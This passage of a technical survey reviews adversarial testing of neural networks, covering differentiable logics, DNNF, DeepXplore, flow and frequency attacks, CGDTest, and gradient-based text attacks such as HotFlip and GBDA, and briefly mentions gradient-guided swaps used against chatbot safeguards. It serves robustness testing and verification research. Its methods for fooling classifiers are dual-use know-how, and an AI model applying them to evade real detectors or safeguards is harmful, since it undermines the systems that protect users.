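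Two smaller tests bear on the loan example. In the first, DL2 searched for a number either below −c or above c, so the loss had the same kind of peak halfway between the alternatives. Every run succeeded, even with c in the millions. In the second, DL2 searched for a change to a handwritten digit whose values increased along each row and column. It solved all nine queries with 756 such conditions, but only one within five minutes with 1,512. In practice, then, a long list of conditions is a much bigger problem than a flat point between two alternatives.

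### Comparing the logics

DL2 is one of several differentiable logics, which turn formulas into losses with usable gradients. Most comparisons of these logics concern training. In *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024) trained networks with each logic and then used an automatically tuned version of PGD to look for violations. The table shows how often the condition still held under this attack and how often the network's label was correct.

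| Condition | Held under attack, DL2 | Held under attack, Łukasiewicz | Correct labels, DL2 | Correct labels, Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related traffic signs have a very high or very low combined probability | 88.6% | 94.2% | 98.3% | 98.1% |
| A rule about even and odd digits | 72.4% | 99.9% | 91.5% | 90.8% |
| If "cat" is likely, "dog" is at least as likely as "frog", and similar rules | 61.7% | 97.1% | 65.5% | 18.7% |

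The last row shows that a network can satisfy "if cat, then dog before frog" by always giving "cat" a low probability, even for pictures of cats. The Łukasiewicz-trained network met its rules this way and became useless as a classifier. A search for inputs can do the same, since an "if" condition also holds when its first part is false. A tester who wants informative inputs should require the first part to be true.

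Flinkow and colleagues found no logic that was best for every task, and the ranking on one task can change with the set-up. In *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine-Learnt Models*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan report a traffic-sign experiment in which Gödel logic, which uses the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or", did best at meeting the group condition. They recommend studying which conditions need which properties instead of looking for a single best logic.

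In DL2, 21,000 ≤ 20,000 is a violation a thousand times larger than 21 ≤ 20. For the fuzzy logics in their 2024 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues remove this dependence on units by dividing the difference by the sum of the two absolute values, which makes both violations 0.024. In the loan example, the accounts would then contribute 0.167 and the term 0.011, whether the term is in months or years. The accounts would dominate, so the division doesn't guarantee a good balance between the two.

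A loss that is flat at zero causes another difficulty when the aim is to break a condition, because the search starts where the condition holds and has no gradient to follow. DL2 handles this by minimising the loss of the negated condition, which has a slope there. Flinkow and colleagues instead maximise the loss of the condition itself, which may explain part of DL2's poorer performance.

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, propose a logic without flat regions, called QLL. A comparison t ≤ t′ becomes the plain difference t − t′, so the value keeps falling after the condition is met. "And" becomes a smooth version of the maximum and "or" a smooth version of the minimum:

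A and B: (1/p) ln(eᵖᵃ + eᵖᵇ)

A or B: −(1/p) ln(e⁻ᵖᵃ + e⁻ᵖᵇ)

a and b are the values of A and B, and a larger p brings the results closer to the true maximum and minimum. With p = 1, the loan record with a term of 40 has a loss of about 4.13 instead of 82. The slopes are about 0.12 for open accounts, −0.12 for total accounts and 0.88 for the term, so the term's slope is about 7 times the size of the other two instead of 16 times. The loss is still flat at the midpoint of 48 months, because the two opposing slopes cancel there.

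They trained small networks with each logic, attacked them, and then ran the verifier Marabou, which can prove that a condition holds for every perturbation within the budget. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Condition | Held under attack, DL2 | Held under attack, QLL | Proved, DL2 | Proved, QLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never confuse clothing with footwear | 99.8% | 99.0% | 31.0% | 87.2% |
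| The correct digit scores highest | 70.4% | 67.7% | 10.4% | 46.0% |
| Predict exactly one of each pair of opposite faces of a die | 90.0% | 51.5% | 3.2% | 14.7% |

DL2 looks equal or better in every row when judged by the attacks alone, but the proofs reverse the ranking. The likely reason is similar to gradient masking. The attack follows the gradient of the logic used in training, so a loss with flat regions also makes violations harder to find. Some of the gap comes from cases that Marabou couldn't settle within 30 seconds. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of over 20 percentage points for both logics on the digits.

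*Property-driven Machine Learning with Differentiable Logics*, by Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, reports an earlier result for a smooth logic that looked even stronger. The verifier proved the condition for all 66 dice images it could settle, compared with none of 49 for DL2. But the condition in that experiment only ruled out predicting two opposite faces together, which is easier to satisfy than requiring exactly one face. Flinkow and colleagues describe the 2026 experiments as demonstrations and acknowledge that they cannot fully explain why QLL works better. The rankings also may not apply to CGD, which changes the input rather than the weights. The warning about attacks applies more directly, since a CGD search that finds nothing may have failed because of its loss.

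### Rewriting the property for ordinary attacks

A tester can also leave the attack unchanged and build the conditions into the network. *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) does this with a tool, DNNF, that converts a property into a set of robustness problems. Testers can then search for violations with FGSM, PGD and other standard attacks.

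Their main example is DroNet, a network that steers a drone from camera images. It outputs a steering angle and a probability of collision. The property requires the angle to stay between −5° and 5° whenever the collision probability is at most 0.1. DNNF processes it as follows:

1. Negate the property. A violation is an image with a collision probability of at most 0.1 and an angle either below −5° or above 5°.
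2. Split the negation at each "or". This gives two problems, one for each direction of steering.
3. Add a layer before the network that maps numbers between 0 and 1 onto the allowed range of each input. DroNet's pixels already run from 0 to 1, so here the layer changes nothing.
4. Add two layers after the network. The first has one ReLU unit per inequality, which outputs the amount by which the inequality fails. The second outputs two scores: the sum of these amounts, and a constant 0.
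5. Attack the extended network as a two-class classifier. Its "correct" answer is the first class, which requires the sum to be above zero.

Suppose an image gives a collision probability of 0.3 and an angle of 8°. In the problem for angles above 5°, the first inequality fails by 0.2 and the second holds, so the sum is 0.2. An attack that brings the sum to zero has found an image that violates the original property. Shriver and colleagues prove that the property holds if and only if all the rewritten problems are robust, so verifiers can use them too. *DNNV* (2021) describes the same kind of translation for verifiers, some of which accept only one type of property.

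The sum in line 4 equals the number CGDTest would compute for these inequalities. CGDTest handles "or" by multiplying the alternatives, whereas DNNF runs a separate search for each. For the loan record, one search would aim for 36 months and another for 60, so each would have a clear direction at 48 months. Unequal scales remain a problem because a sum may combine degrees with probabilities.

DNNF also shows that Nagisetty and colleagues make too strong a claim when they say FGSM can test only adversarial robustness in images. The sign step works on any differentiable network, including one with extra layers that encode a property. A single step is still a crude search here, because the allowed inputs now fill the whole unit cube. The cube contains every point within max-norm distance 0.5 of its centre, so a full step from the centre lands in a corner whenever every gradient entry is nonzero.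 Iterated attacks can also reach the interior.

Shriver and colleagues report that the method finds violations efficiently and scales to networks that verifiers can't handle. In Nagisetty and colleagues' run of the 2021 verification competition's benchmarks, DNNF came last of 13 tools. But the score, PAR2, counts every unsolved case as twice the time limit, and a tool that only looks for violations can't solve a case where the property holds. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) applies DNNF outside image classification. It trains a network to imitate a physical system, then uses DNNF to run FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and PGD against a safety requirement. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2025) proposes a related goal for attacks on image models, which is to break a rule linking visible concepts to a class. Ordinary adversarial attacks are a special case of this.

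The method requires every condition to be a linear inequality or a combination of linear inequalities. "Open ≤ total" qualifies, but the formula for a loan's monthly instalment doesn't, because it multiplies features and raises them to powers. CGD can use that formula directly. Splitting at each "or" can also require a very large number of attacks. A record that must satisfy ten separate either-or conditions would need 1,024 attacks, one for each combination.

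## Images: spatial changes, label conditions and realism

An altered image is useful as a test only if a person would still give it the same label. An image can meet every formal rule of its format and fail this condition. Clipping keeps each pixel within its legal range, and pixel values don't have to add up to a given total. No one has a formula for whether a person would keep the label, so testers use a condition that a program can compute instead, such as a limit on the kind of change or a rule about the model's scores.

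### Changes a camera could produce

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, restricted the kind of change by editing the gradient. Their tool takes several networks trained for the same task and looks for an image on which they disagree, so it needs no correct label. It starts from an image that all the networks assign to class c, picks one network j at random and climbs the gradient of

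Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂fₙ(x),

where Fₖ(x)[c] is network k's probability for class c. The first two terms push network j away from c while the others stay there. The third, fₙ(x), is the output of a hidden neuron that no earlier test has activated, and it steers the search towards unexplored parts of the networks. λ₁ and λ₂ are weights.

Before each step, a rule rewrites the gradient so that the step can make only one kind of change:

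- For lighting, the tool averages all the gradient entries. If the average is positive, every pixel brightens by the same amount. If it is negative, every pixel darkens.
- For an object blocking the view, it uses only the entries inside one rectangle.
- For dirt on the lens, it picks several small patches and changes a patch only if its average entry is negative, so patches can only get darker.

Suppose an image has four pixels and the gradient is (0.9, −0.5, −0.2, 0.2). The average is positive, at 0.1, so the lighting rule brightens all four pixels. With a change of 0.1 per pixel, the linear approximation predicts a gain of 0.04, compared with 0.18 for the sign step. No other uniform change of that size has a larger predicted gain. The lighting rule is in effect FGSM with a single feature, overall brightness, whose derivative is the sum of the pixels' derivatives.

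Pei and colleagues first considered adding the conditions to the objective with Lagrange multipliers, which work much like penalties, but the optimiser couldn't easily handle most of the conditions. If a rule edits the gradient instead, every intermediate image satisfies the condition, since the original does.

Using only the lighting rule and 2,000 starting images per network, the search found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each of three steering networks and at least 1,969 for each of three ImageNet classifiers. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left in the original scene but turned right, into the guardrail, in a slightly darker version. The approach also worked on Android malware detectors. There, the rule allowed the search only to add entries to an app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components, and all 2,000 starting apps led to a disagreement.

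A disagreement proves that at least one network is wrong, provided the new image still has a right answer. The lighting rule doesn't guarantee that it does. The published algorithm keeps changing the image until the networks disagree, with no limit on the total change, so it could darken a road until nobody could tell which way it turns. The algorithm also misses any error that all the networks share, and adversarial examples often transfer between models. In the experiments, disagreements were harder to find between similar networks. The search took 257 steps on average for two small digit classifiers whose training sets differed by 10,000 images, but found no disagreement in 1,000 steps when the sets differed by one image.

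### Moving pixels instead of recolouring them

Shifting an image slightly can exceed a max-norm budget without changing how the image looks, so Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, searched over pixel positions instead of brightness values. Each pixel in the new image has a displacement (Δu, Δv) and takes its value from the original image at that offset. Together, the displacements form a flow field.

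Displacements are usually fractions of a pixel, so the method blends the four nearest original pixels in proportion to their closeness. Along one row, suppose a pixel has brightness 0.2 and its right-hand neighbour 0.8. A new pixel sampled a quarter of the way across gets 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. The blend changes by 0.6 per pixel of displacement, and the chain rule uses this slope to convert the input gradient into a gradient over displacements. In a patch of uniform colour, the slope is zero and moving the pixels has no effect, which explains why Xiao and colleagues found the largest displacements near the edges of objects.

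To keep the picture from tearing, they add a flow loss, which measures how differently neighbouring pixels move:

L_flow = Σₚ Σ_q √((Δuₚ − Δu_q)² + (Δvₚ − Δv_q)²),

where p runs over all pixels and q over the neighbours of p. Moving the whole image by the same amount costs nothing, while moving one pixel away from its neighbours is expensive. The search minimises L_adv + τL_flow. L_adv is the gap between the highest other score and the score of a chosen wrong class, and it reaches zero once the wrong class wins. With τ = 0.05 and L-BFGS as the optimiser, this is Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 search with bending in place of distance.

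The method fooled undefended networks almost every time, with success rates of 99.95% or more on MNIST and 98.84% or more on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on PGD examples resisted better, but much less well than they resisted changes to pixel values:

| Network trained on PGD examples | FGSM | Carlini/Wagner | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 4.4% | 2.96% | 48.38% |
| MNIST, model B | 9.0% | 3.0% | 49.82% |
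| MNIST, model C | 2.1% | 0.98% | 28.13% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 22.8% | 21.4% | 49.19% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet-34 | 14.9% | 13.90% | 31.6% |

Training against one kind of change evidently gives limited protection against another. The size of the difference is harder to interpret because the columns don't share the same limit on changes. The pixel attacks had to stay within 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, while the flow attack had only a penalty, so it could accept a higher penalty when a network was hard to fool.

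Xiao and colleagues also showed people an original image and its altered version side by side for two seconds and asked which was more realistic. Over 2,740 judgements, participants chose the altered image 47% of the time, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference. This is better evidence of realism than any distance measure, but it covers large photographs altered to fool an undefended network. The images that fooled defended networks were small digits and CIFAR-10 pictures, which may have needed more distortion. Participants also judged realism rather than class, and a realistic image can still have changed class, as when a bent 4 becomes a good 9.

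Later work brings flow closer to FGSM. *Joint Adversarial Training* (2019) maximises the ordinary classification loss over the flow field, and *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) replaces the flow loss with a norm budget on the displacements. With both changes, the sign step's formula applies to displacements instead of brightness values. However, a max-norm budget limits only how far each pixel moves, so a sign step could send two adjacent pixels in opposite directions.

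### Matching the noise to the picture

Other researchers still add noise to the image but try to make it blend in. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse ones that span the picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. *MANI-Pure* (2025) finds that common attacks concentrate their noise in the fine patterns. This makes the noise look grainy and lets a filter remove some of it.

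A sign step can contain more fine detail than the part of the image it changes. If two neighbouring pixels have values 0.6 and 0.5, their coarse part (the average) is 0.55 and their fine part (half the difference) is 0.05. A sign step of (+0.1, −0.1) has a coarse part of 0 and a fine part of 0.1, twice that of the original pixels.

Earlier frequency-based attacks used a fixed mask. In experiments described by RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research institute, the mask kept only low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies. One setting kept about 18% of the frequency components of a 299-by-299-pixel perturbation. A fixed mask is the same for photographs of gravel and sky, although gravel could hide far more fine noise.

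Masatomo Yoshida and Masahiro Okuda published Input-Frequency Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation (IFAP) in *IEEE Access* in December 2025. According to Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026), IFAP generates a perturbation from the model's gradients, splits it into wave patterns with the discrete cosine transform, and shapes their strengths to follow an envelope taken from the image's own spectrum. In tests on house numbers, everyday objects and textures such as terrain and fabric, its images resembled the originals in structure and texture more closely than those of existing methods. They still caused errors in a wide range of networks, and JPEG compression and blurring reduced their effect less than with existing methods.

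One of the measures, Freq_Cossim, compares the spectrum of the noise with that of the image. Yoshida and Okuda designed it themselves, and it measures the very property that IFAP enforces, so the structural comparisons and the survival tests are stronger evidence. Matching the spectrum is also limited as a side constraint, because it fixes how much fine detail the noise contains across the whole picture but not where that detail appears. Noise that matches a photograph of a gravel beach could still add some of the gravel's texture to the sky.

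### CGDTest's image experiment

DeepXplore, the flow attack and IFAP each build one kind of condition into the search. CGDTest instead lets the tester write the condition as a formula, and adds the formula's constraint loss to the classification loss. Nagisetty and colleagues compared it with 13 other tools on image networks of 6,000 to 138 million parameters, using 25 test images per network and a limit of 600 seconds per case. They used three properties: an ordinary max-norm budget, a "disguised" condition that the correct class must rank second, and a limit on the flow loss.

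The scores below are PAR2, the total running time in seconds with 1,200 added for each unsolved case. A dash means the tool couldn't take the property as input.

| Tool | Max norm | Disguised | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGDTest | 18,476 | 143,011 | 45,171 |
| AutoAttack | 17,459 | – | – |
| Brendel & Bethge attack | 18,260 | – | – |
| Carlini/Wagner | 19,713 | – | – |
| BIM | 23,121 | – | – |
| FGSM | 43,221 | – | – |
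| Crown-IBP (verifier) | 585,099 | 606,400 | – |
| Genetic algorithm | 703,212 | 735,509 | 761,187 |
| Random fuzzing | 734,822 | 780,000 | 780,000 |

Random fuzzing's score of 780,000 is 650 times 1,200, which suggests that each property had 650 cases and that fuzzing solved none of the last two kinds. If so, the other scores put an upper limit on each tool's failures. On the max-norm property, CGDTest failed at most 15 times and AutoAttack at most 14. Their scores differ by 1,017 seconds, less than the penalty for one failure, so the two tools performed about equally well. FGSM failed at most 36 times, so a single sign step solved at least 94% of the cases.

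How impressive that result is depends on the budget, which Nagisetty and colleagues give as 0.2 in their main text and 0.02 in their appendix. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.2 allows a plainly visible change and is more than six times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, while 0.02 is about two thirds of the usual budget. FGSM's high success rate is easier to reconcile with 0.2, but the scores alone aren't enough to determine which budget was used.

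CGDTest won by a wide margin on the other two properties. It solved at least 531 of the 650 disguised cases, while Crown-IBP, the next best, solved between 145 and 289. It solved at least 613 of the flow cases, while the genetic algorithm solved between 16 and 31. Nagisetty and colleagues report these as improvements of 309% and over 1,500%, although their own scores give 324% for the first.

The margins reflect which tools CGDTest was compared with. Six of the 13 other tools couldn't accept the disguised condition and 11 couldn't accept the flow condition. Both groups included every other gradient method, so CGDTest was compared only with verifiers, which scale poorly to large networks, and searches that use no gradient. The comparison left out Xiao and colleagues' own attack, which was the obvious alternative on flow and rarely failed against undefended networks. It also left out DNNF,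 which could express the disguised condition by running a separate attack for each class that might rank first. The experiment shows that CGDTest accepts more kinds of property than the usual attacks, but it provides little evidence that CGDTest searches better than a gradient attack given the same property.

The flow condition is also incompletely defined. Nagisetty and colleagues write the flow loss as a function of two images, but Xiao and colleagues' loss takes a flow field, which two images don't determine. Any displacement within a uniformly grey area gives the same picture, and no displacement can produce a pixel brighter than everything in the original. CGDTest must therefore estimate the displacements, and the meaning of the limit depends on how it does so. Nagisetty and colleagues describe no estimation method and state no limit for this property.

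The 2022 neural network verification competition tested CGDTest independently on more conventional properties. The organisers ran all the tools on equal-cost hardware, and CGDTest came fifth of 11 overall and second in three categories. It was the only entrant that couldn't prove a property true, so it could score only on cases with a violation to find. Fifth place is a good result given that limitation, though its score of 408 was far behind the winner's 1,275.

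### What a label condition lets through

The disguised condition has a reasonable motive. Reading a 1 as a 7, with 1 ranked second, is a more interesting mistake than reading it as an 8. Nagisetty and colleagues also give the example of a wanted person who disguises himself at an airport, where the recognition system may rank the right identity second. But the condition as they write it constrains only the network's scores and not the distance to the original image, so a picture of anything can satisfy it.

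The condition is easy to meet when starting from a real image, even with tools that don't let users specify it. Along a straight line from the original image to any successful FGSM example, the correct class has the highest score at the start but not at the end. Where it first loses the lead, it ties with the class that overtakes it, so just beyond that point it ranks second, barring a three-way tie. Bisecting the line a few times locates such a point, and the resulting image is closer to the original than the FGSM example was. The dashes in the disguised column therefore mean that users couldn't specify the condition in those tools, not that the attacks couldn't meet it.

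Starting from noise is riskier, and the published CGD algorithm starts from a random vector. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tested several classifiers on random noise in 2014, counting an error whenever a network gave any class a probability above 50%. They called such inputs "rubbish class" examples, meaning inputs that a person would assign to none of the available classes.

| Data format | Model | Error rate on noise | Average confidence when wrong |
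|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | maxout network, softmax output | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| MNIST | maxout network, separate output per class | 68% | 87.9% |
| MNIST | softmax regression | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| MNIST | RBF network | 0% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional maxout network | 93.4% | 84.4% |

The MNIST noise followed a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about two thirds of its values lay outside the valid range from 0 to 1. A range check would have rejected those inputs. But linear units respond more strongly to inputs further from the training data, and the RBF network, which has no such units, made no errors on this noise.

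Networks assign pure noise to some classes far more often than others. Of the noise images that the MNIST maxout network wrongly classified as digits, 45.3% were labelled 5 and none were labelled 8. To produce a chosen label, Goodfellow and colleagues added one gradient step towards that class. On CIFAR-10 this succeeded 75.3% of the time on average, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks, and a failed attempt could be repeated with new noise. The resulting images still looked like static. Training a network to reject pure noise reduced its error rate on noise to zero, but noise with a gradient step added still caused errors.

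A search that starts from noise and only has to satisfy a condition on the scores can succeed with a meaningless picture. The disguised condition, which requires a given label to rank second, is even easier to meet than reaching a chosen class is. Every image has some class in second place, so with ten classes, a random image satisfies the condition for exactly one label without any search.

This makes it puzzling that random fuzzing apparently solved none of the 650 disguised cases in CGDTest's experiment, since fresh random images should have solved many of them within seconds. Perhaps the fuzzer made only small changes to the original images, or the condition used in the experiment was stricter than the published one. Either way, we can't tell from the success count how many of CGDTest's disguised images resembled anything recognizable. A tester can remove this doubt by starting from the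 real image and adding a distance limit to the formula.

### How many generated images are valid

*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) checked the output of three test generators, including DeepXplore, with a model that had learned what the training images look like. All three produced a significant number of invalid inputs. These inputs also inflated coverage scores, because they activated neurons that ordinary images do not. This is a particular concern for DeepXplore, which deliberately tries to activate such neurons.

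Riccio and Tonella (2023), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, had 220 people assess the output of five generators on three classification tasks. The assessors considered 84% of the inputs valid, but some valid images no longer had the label that the generator expected, which produces false alarms. Automatic validators agreed with the assessors 78% of the time and did worse on richly detailed images, so they can reduce manual checking but not replace it.

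More recent attacks use generative models to produce the test image itself. A diffusion model, which has learned what realistic images look like, turns noise into a picture in many small steps, and the attack nudges those steps towards an image that the tested model gets wrong. This doesn't guarantee a valid image either. Wang, Wang and colleagues point out in *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation* that the nudges in existing methods can accumulate until the result no longer resembles real data. When the attack starts from a written instruction instead of an original image, the tester must also decide which pictures satisfy the instruction. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) notes that this boundary is hard to define, which affects how researchers evaluate the generators.

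### Rules about what the picture shows

*Attack logics, not outputs*, a 2025 position paper by Raik Dankworth and Gesina Schwalbe, proposes writing conditions about an image's visible content. An ordinary attack on a stop-sign detector succeeds when the network no longer outputs "stop sign". But the change may have caused the network to detect grey instead of red, in which case the new output is consistent with the wrongly detected colour. Dankworth and Schwalbe want attacks that break a rule such as "if it is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign", so the network must still detect red and an octagon but output that there is no stop sign.

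Most networks have no output for a concept such as "red". The proposed solution is to train a linear classifier for each concept on the activations of a hidden layer, using a small set of labelled examples and leaving the network's weights unchanged. The concept scores and the network's ordinary output then go into a differentiable logic, so any gradient attack can search for a violation.

The choice of logic matters here as it did for CGD. Suppose the scores are 0.9 for red, 0.8 for octagonal and 0.95 for stop sign. If "and" means multiplication, the rule is violated to degree 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.036, and the attack has a nonzero gradient to follow. Under Łukasiewicz logic, the violation and its gradient are both zero, so the attack can't start.

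Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that adding a concept condition to an ordinary attack can only shrink the set of outputs that count as adversarial, which they call a reduced search space. Having fewer such outputs doesn't necessarily make one easier to find. They have not yet tested their hypotheses that the search becomes faster in practice and that the resulting images would be especially useful for retraining.

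The concept classifiers also make mistakes. An attack could turn the sign grey while the "red" classifier still outputs red, and a change in the network's prediction would then be justified. The rule constrains the image using the concepts the network detects in it, which is closer to a person's judgement than a condition on class scores, but a tester would still have to check the image.

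## Text: from gradients to words

Words are discrete, so they can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. Language models represent each word as a list of continuous numbers called a word vector, so a tester can still compute an input gradient and take a sign step. But the resulting vector almost never matches a word in the model's vocabulary.

A small change to a text is also less certain to go unnoticed, or to preserve the correct label, than a small change to an image. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that two different texts are never indistinguishable. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, add that changing one word can reverse the correct label. Without a constraint that preserves the label, an attack on a film-review classifier could replace "amazing" with "awful".

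### A step that lands between words

Suppose a classifier correctly labels the review "a good film" as positive. Each word vector has two numbers, and "good" is (0.6, 0.2). The input gradient at that position is (−1, 0.5), so a sign step with ε = 0.1 leads to (0.5, 0.3). The dictionary offers these words:

| Word | Vector | Distance from (0.5, 0.3) | Direction from "good" | Estimated change in loss |
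|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.14 | – | 0 |
| decent | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.22 | (−, +) | +0.40 |
| great | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.40 | (+, +) | −0.25 |
| awful | (−0.7, 0.3) | 1.20 | (−, +) | +1.35 |

The nearest word is still "good", so rounding undoes the step. With ε = 0.2 the nearest word is "decent", which is a useful test. With ε = 1 it is "awful", and a classifier that outputs "negative" is correct. The right step size differs from word to word because it depends on how densely words fill the space nearby.

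### Taking the nearest word

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, attacked a film-review classifier that had a 10,000-word dictionary and represented each word as 128 numbers. Their method goes through the review word by word. At each position it picks the dictionary word whose direction from the original best matches the signs of the gradient. With 128 numbers there are 2¹²⁸ possible sign patterns, so a perfect match is unlikely. The rule also ignores distance, so "decent" and "awful" in the example above match the signs equally well.

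The attack made the classifier misclassify all 2,000 training reviews by changing an average of 9.18 words out of 71.06. One altered review began "Excellent wouldn't rent this one", with "Excellent" in place of "I". A reader can still tell that the reviewer disliked the film, but nobody would write that sentence. Papernot and colleagues left the problem of keeping altered reviews grammatical to future work. They also measured success on reviews that the classifier had trained on, where its accuracy had been 100%. Its accuracy on new reviews was 78.21%.

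Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods*, stayed closer to FGSM. They applied gradient attacks designed for images to the word vectors, then replaced each result with the nearest real word. They measured quality with the Word Mover's Distance, which adds up how far the words of one text must move in the vector space to become the other text. They reported many cases in which changing one word changed the label. But they withdrew the paper two days after posting it, saying it lacked "some crucial details", so later tests of the same idea are better evidence.

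*TextBugger* (2018) used FGSM with nearest-word search as a baseline against three classifiers on two collections of film reviews. The baseline succeeded on 25.0% to 41.1% of the reviews. Changing words at random succeeded on at most 2.7%, so the gradient helped. But TextBugger's own attack succeeded on 80.2% to 95.2%. It uses the gradient only to choose which words to change, and then tries near-synonyms and misspellings such as "fo0lish". Some of its advantage may come from the misspellings, which a nearest-word search can't produce.

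Xu and colleagues compared six attacks after tuning each one to reduce a classifier's accuracy by about the same amount. The sign step with nearest-word search tended to produce "word salad", and its texts became much worse when it had to reduce accuracy further. This is partly because a sign step moves every word in the text at once. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) instead changes only the word with the largest perturbation. In one of its examples, replacing "this" with "that" turned a negative prediction positive without altering the meaning.

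### Scoring every possible swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, avoided the space between words by considering only legal replacements. To first order, replacing a with b changes the loss by

g · (e_b − e_a),

where g is the gradient at that position and e_a and e_b are the two vectors. This gives the last column of the table above. The sign step maximises the same linear approximation over every point in a cube, while HotFlip maximises it over a list of real swaps. Rounding is therefore unnecessary.

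HotFlip mainly changes characters. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 symbols allows 13,800 single-character swaps, and HotFlip can estimate the effect of all of them from one gradient. To combine several swaps, it keeps the most promising partial edits (ten in the experiments) and computes a new gradient for each before adding another swap. The estimate is less accurate than for images because a swap has a fixed size, while a tester can make an image perturbation small enough for the approximation to hold.

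Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a classifier that sorts news into four topics. They changed at most 10% of the characters and only accepted swaps that produced non-words, since turning one real word into another is more likely to change the meaning. HotFlip made the classifier mislabel more than 90% of the texts, even when success required the classifier to have 90% confidence in the wrong topic. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about Soweto's 100th birthday changed the classifier's label from world news to science and technology. People's median accuracy fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%, so most of the altered texts kept their topic.

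Training on real swaps also worked better than training on noisy character vectors:

| Training | Error on ordinary texts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With noise added to the character vectors | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With random character swaps | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With HotFlip swaps | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Replacing whole words was much harder. Without constraints, HotFlip would choose "awful" in the example, which changes the correct label. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore required the original word and its replacement to have the same part of speech and a cosine similarity above 0.8, and they excluded common function words. "Decent" passes the similarity test at 0.82, while "awful" fails at −0.75. On real film reviews, these conditions left only 41 successful examples, 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. In one, replacing "good"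 with "terrific" in "'enigma' is a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse" made the classifier label a scathing review positive.

Xu and colleagues found that a single HotFlip word swap reduced a film-review classifier's accuracy from 78.8% to 30.1%. They list similarity conditions for another attack, TextFooler, but not for HotFlip. Ebrahimi and colleagues used different classifiers and data, but the contrast with their 2% result suggests that the similarity conditions matter more than the search. Researchers have since used gradient-guided swaps to attack chatbot safeguards.

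### Optimising a distribution over words

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) makes the choice of word continuous. Its Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA) gives every dictionary entry a probability at every position and feeds the model the average of the entries' vectors, weighted by those probabilities. If the word is 90% "good" and 10% "decent", the input is (0.57, 0.22). Gradient descent can then shift the probabilities gradually, and the tester draws actual words from them at the end.

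An average of several words can fool a model even when none of them does so alone. GBDA reduces this problem by adding random noise to the scores behind the probabilities and sharpening the result, a technique called the Gumbel-softmax. The model's inputs are then mostly mixtures dominated by one word. Some final texts may still not fool the model, so GBDA draws up to 100 and stops at the first that does.

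The search minimises a sum of three losses:

classification loss + λ₁ × fluency loss + λ₂ × similarity loss.

The classification loss reaches zero once a wrong class leads by a chosen margin. The fluency loss is high when a language model assigns the sequence of words a low probability. The similarity loss uses BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts using vectors that depend on context. The fluency and similarity losses are the same general kind of penalty as CGD's constraint loss, but in practice they are never exactly zero, so their weights determine how much an attack can distort the text.

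In this example, the weight on the similarity loss determines which word the search selects. Each word's score is its estimated gain minus the weighted similarity loss, where the loss is 1 minus the word's cosine similarity to "good". With a weight of 1, "decent" scores 0.22 and "awful" scores −0.40, so the search selects "decent". With a weight of 0.5, the scores are 0.31 and 0.48, so it selects "awful".

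Guo and colleagues attacked classifiers built on BERT, a language model from 2018. The table gives accuracy after each attack. The GBDA column headed "via GPT-2" covers texts optimised against GPT-2 and then tried on the BERT classifier. BERT-Attack and TextFooler replace words without using gradients.

| Task | Before | GBDA, full access | GBDA, via GPT-2 | BERT-Attack | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
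| News topics | 95.1% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 10.6% | 12.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 97.3% | 4.7% | 2.6% | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| IMDB film reviews | 93.0% | 3.0% | 8.5% | 11.4% | 13.6% |

On the Yelp reviews, GBDA did better without access to the target model, perhaps because that version could draw up to 1,000 texts instead of 100. Generating an example took about 20 seconds, roughly as long as BERT-Attack took.

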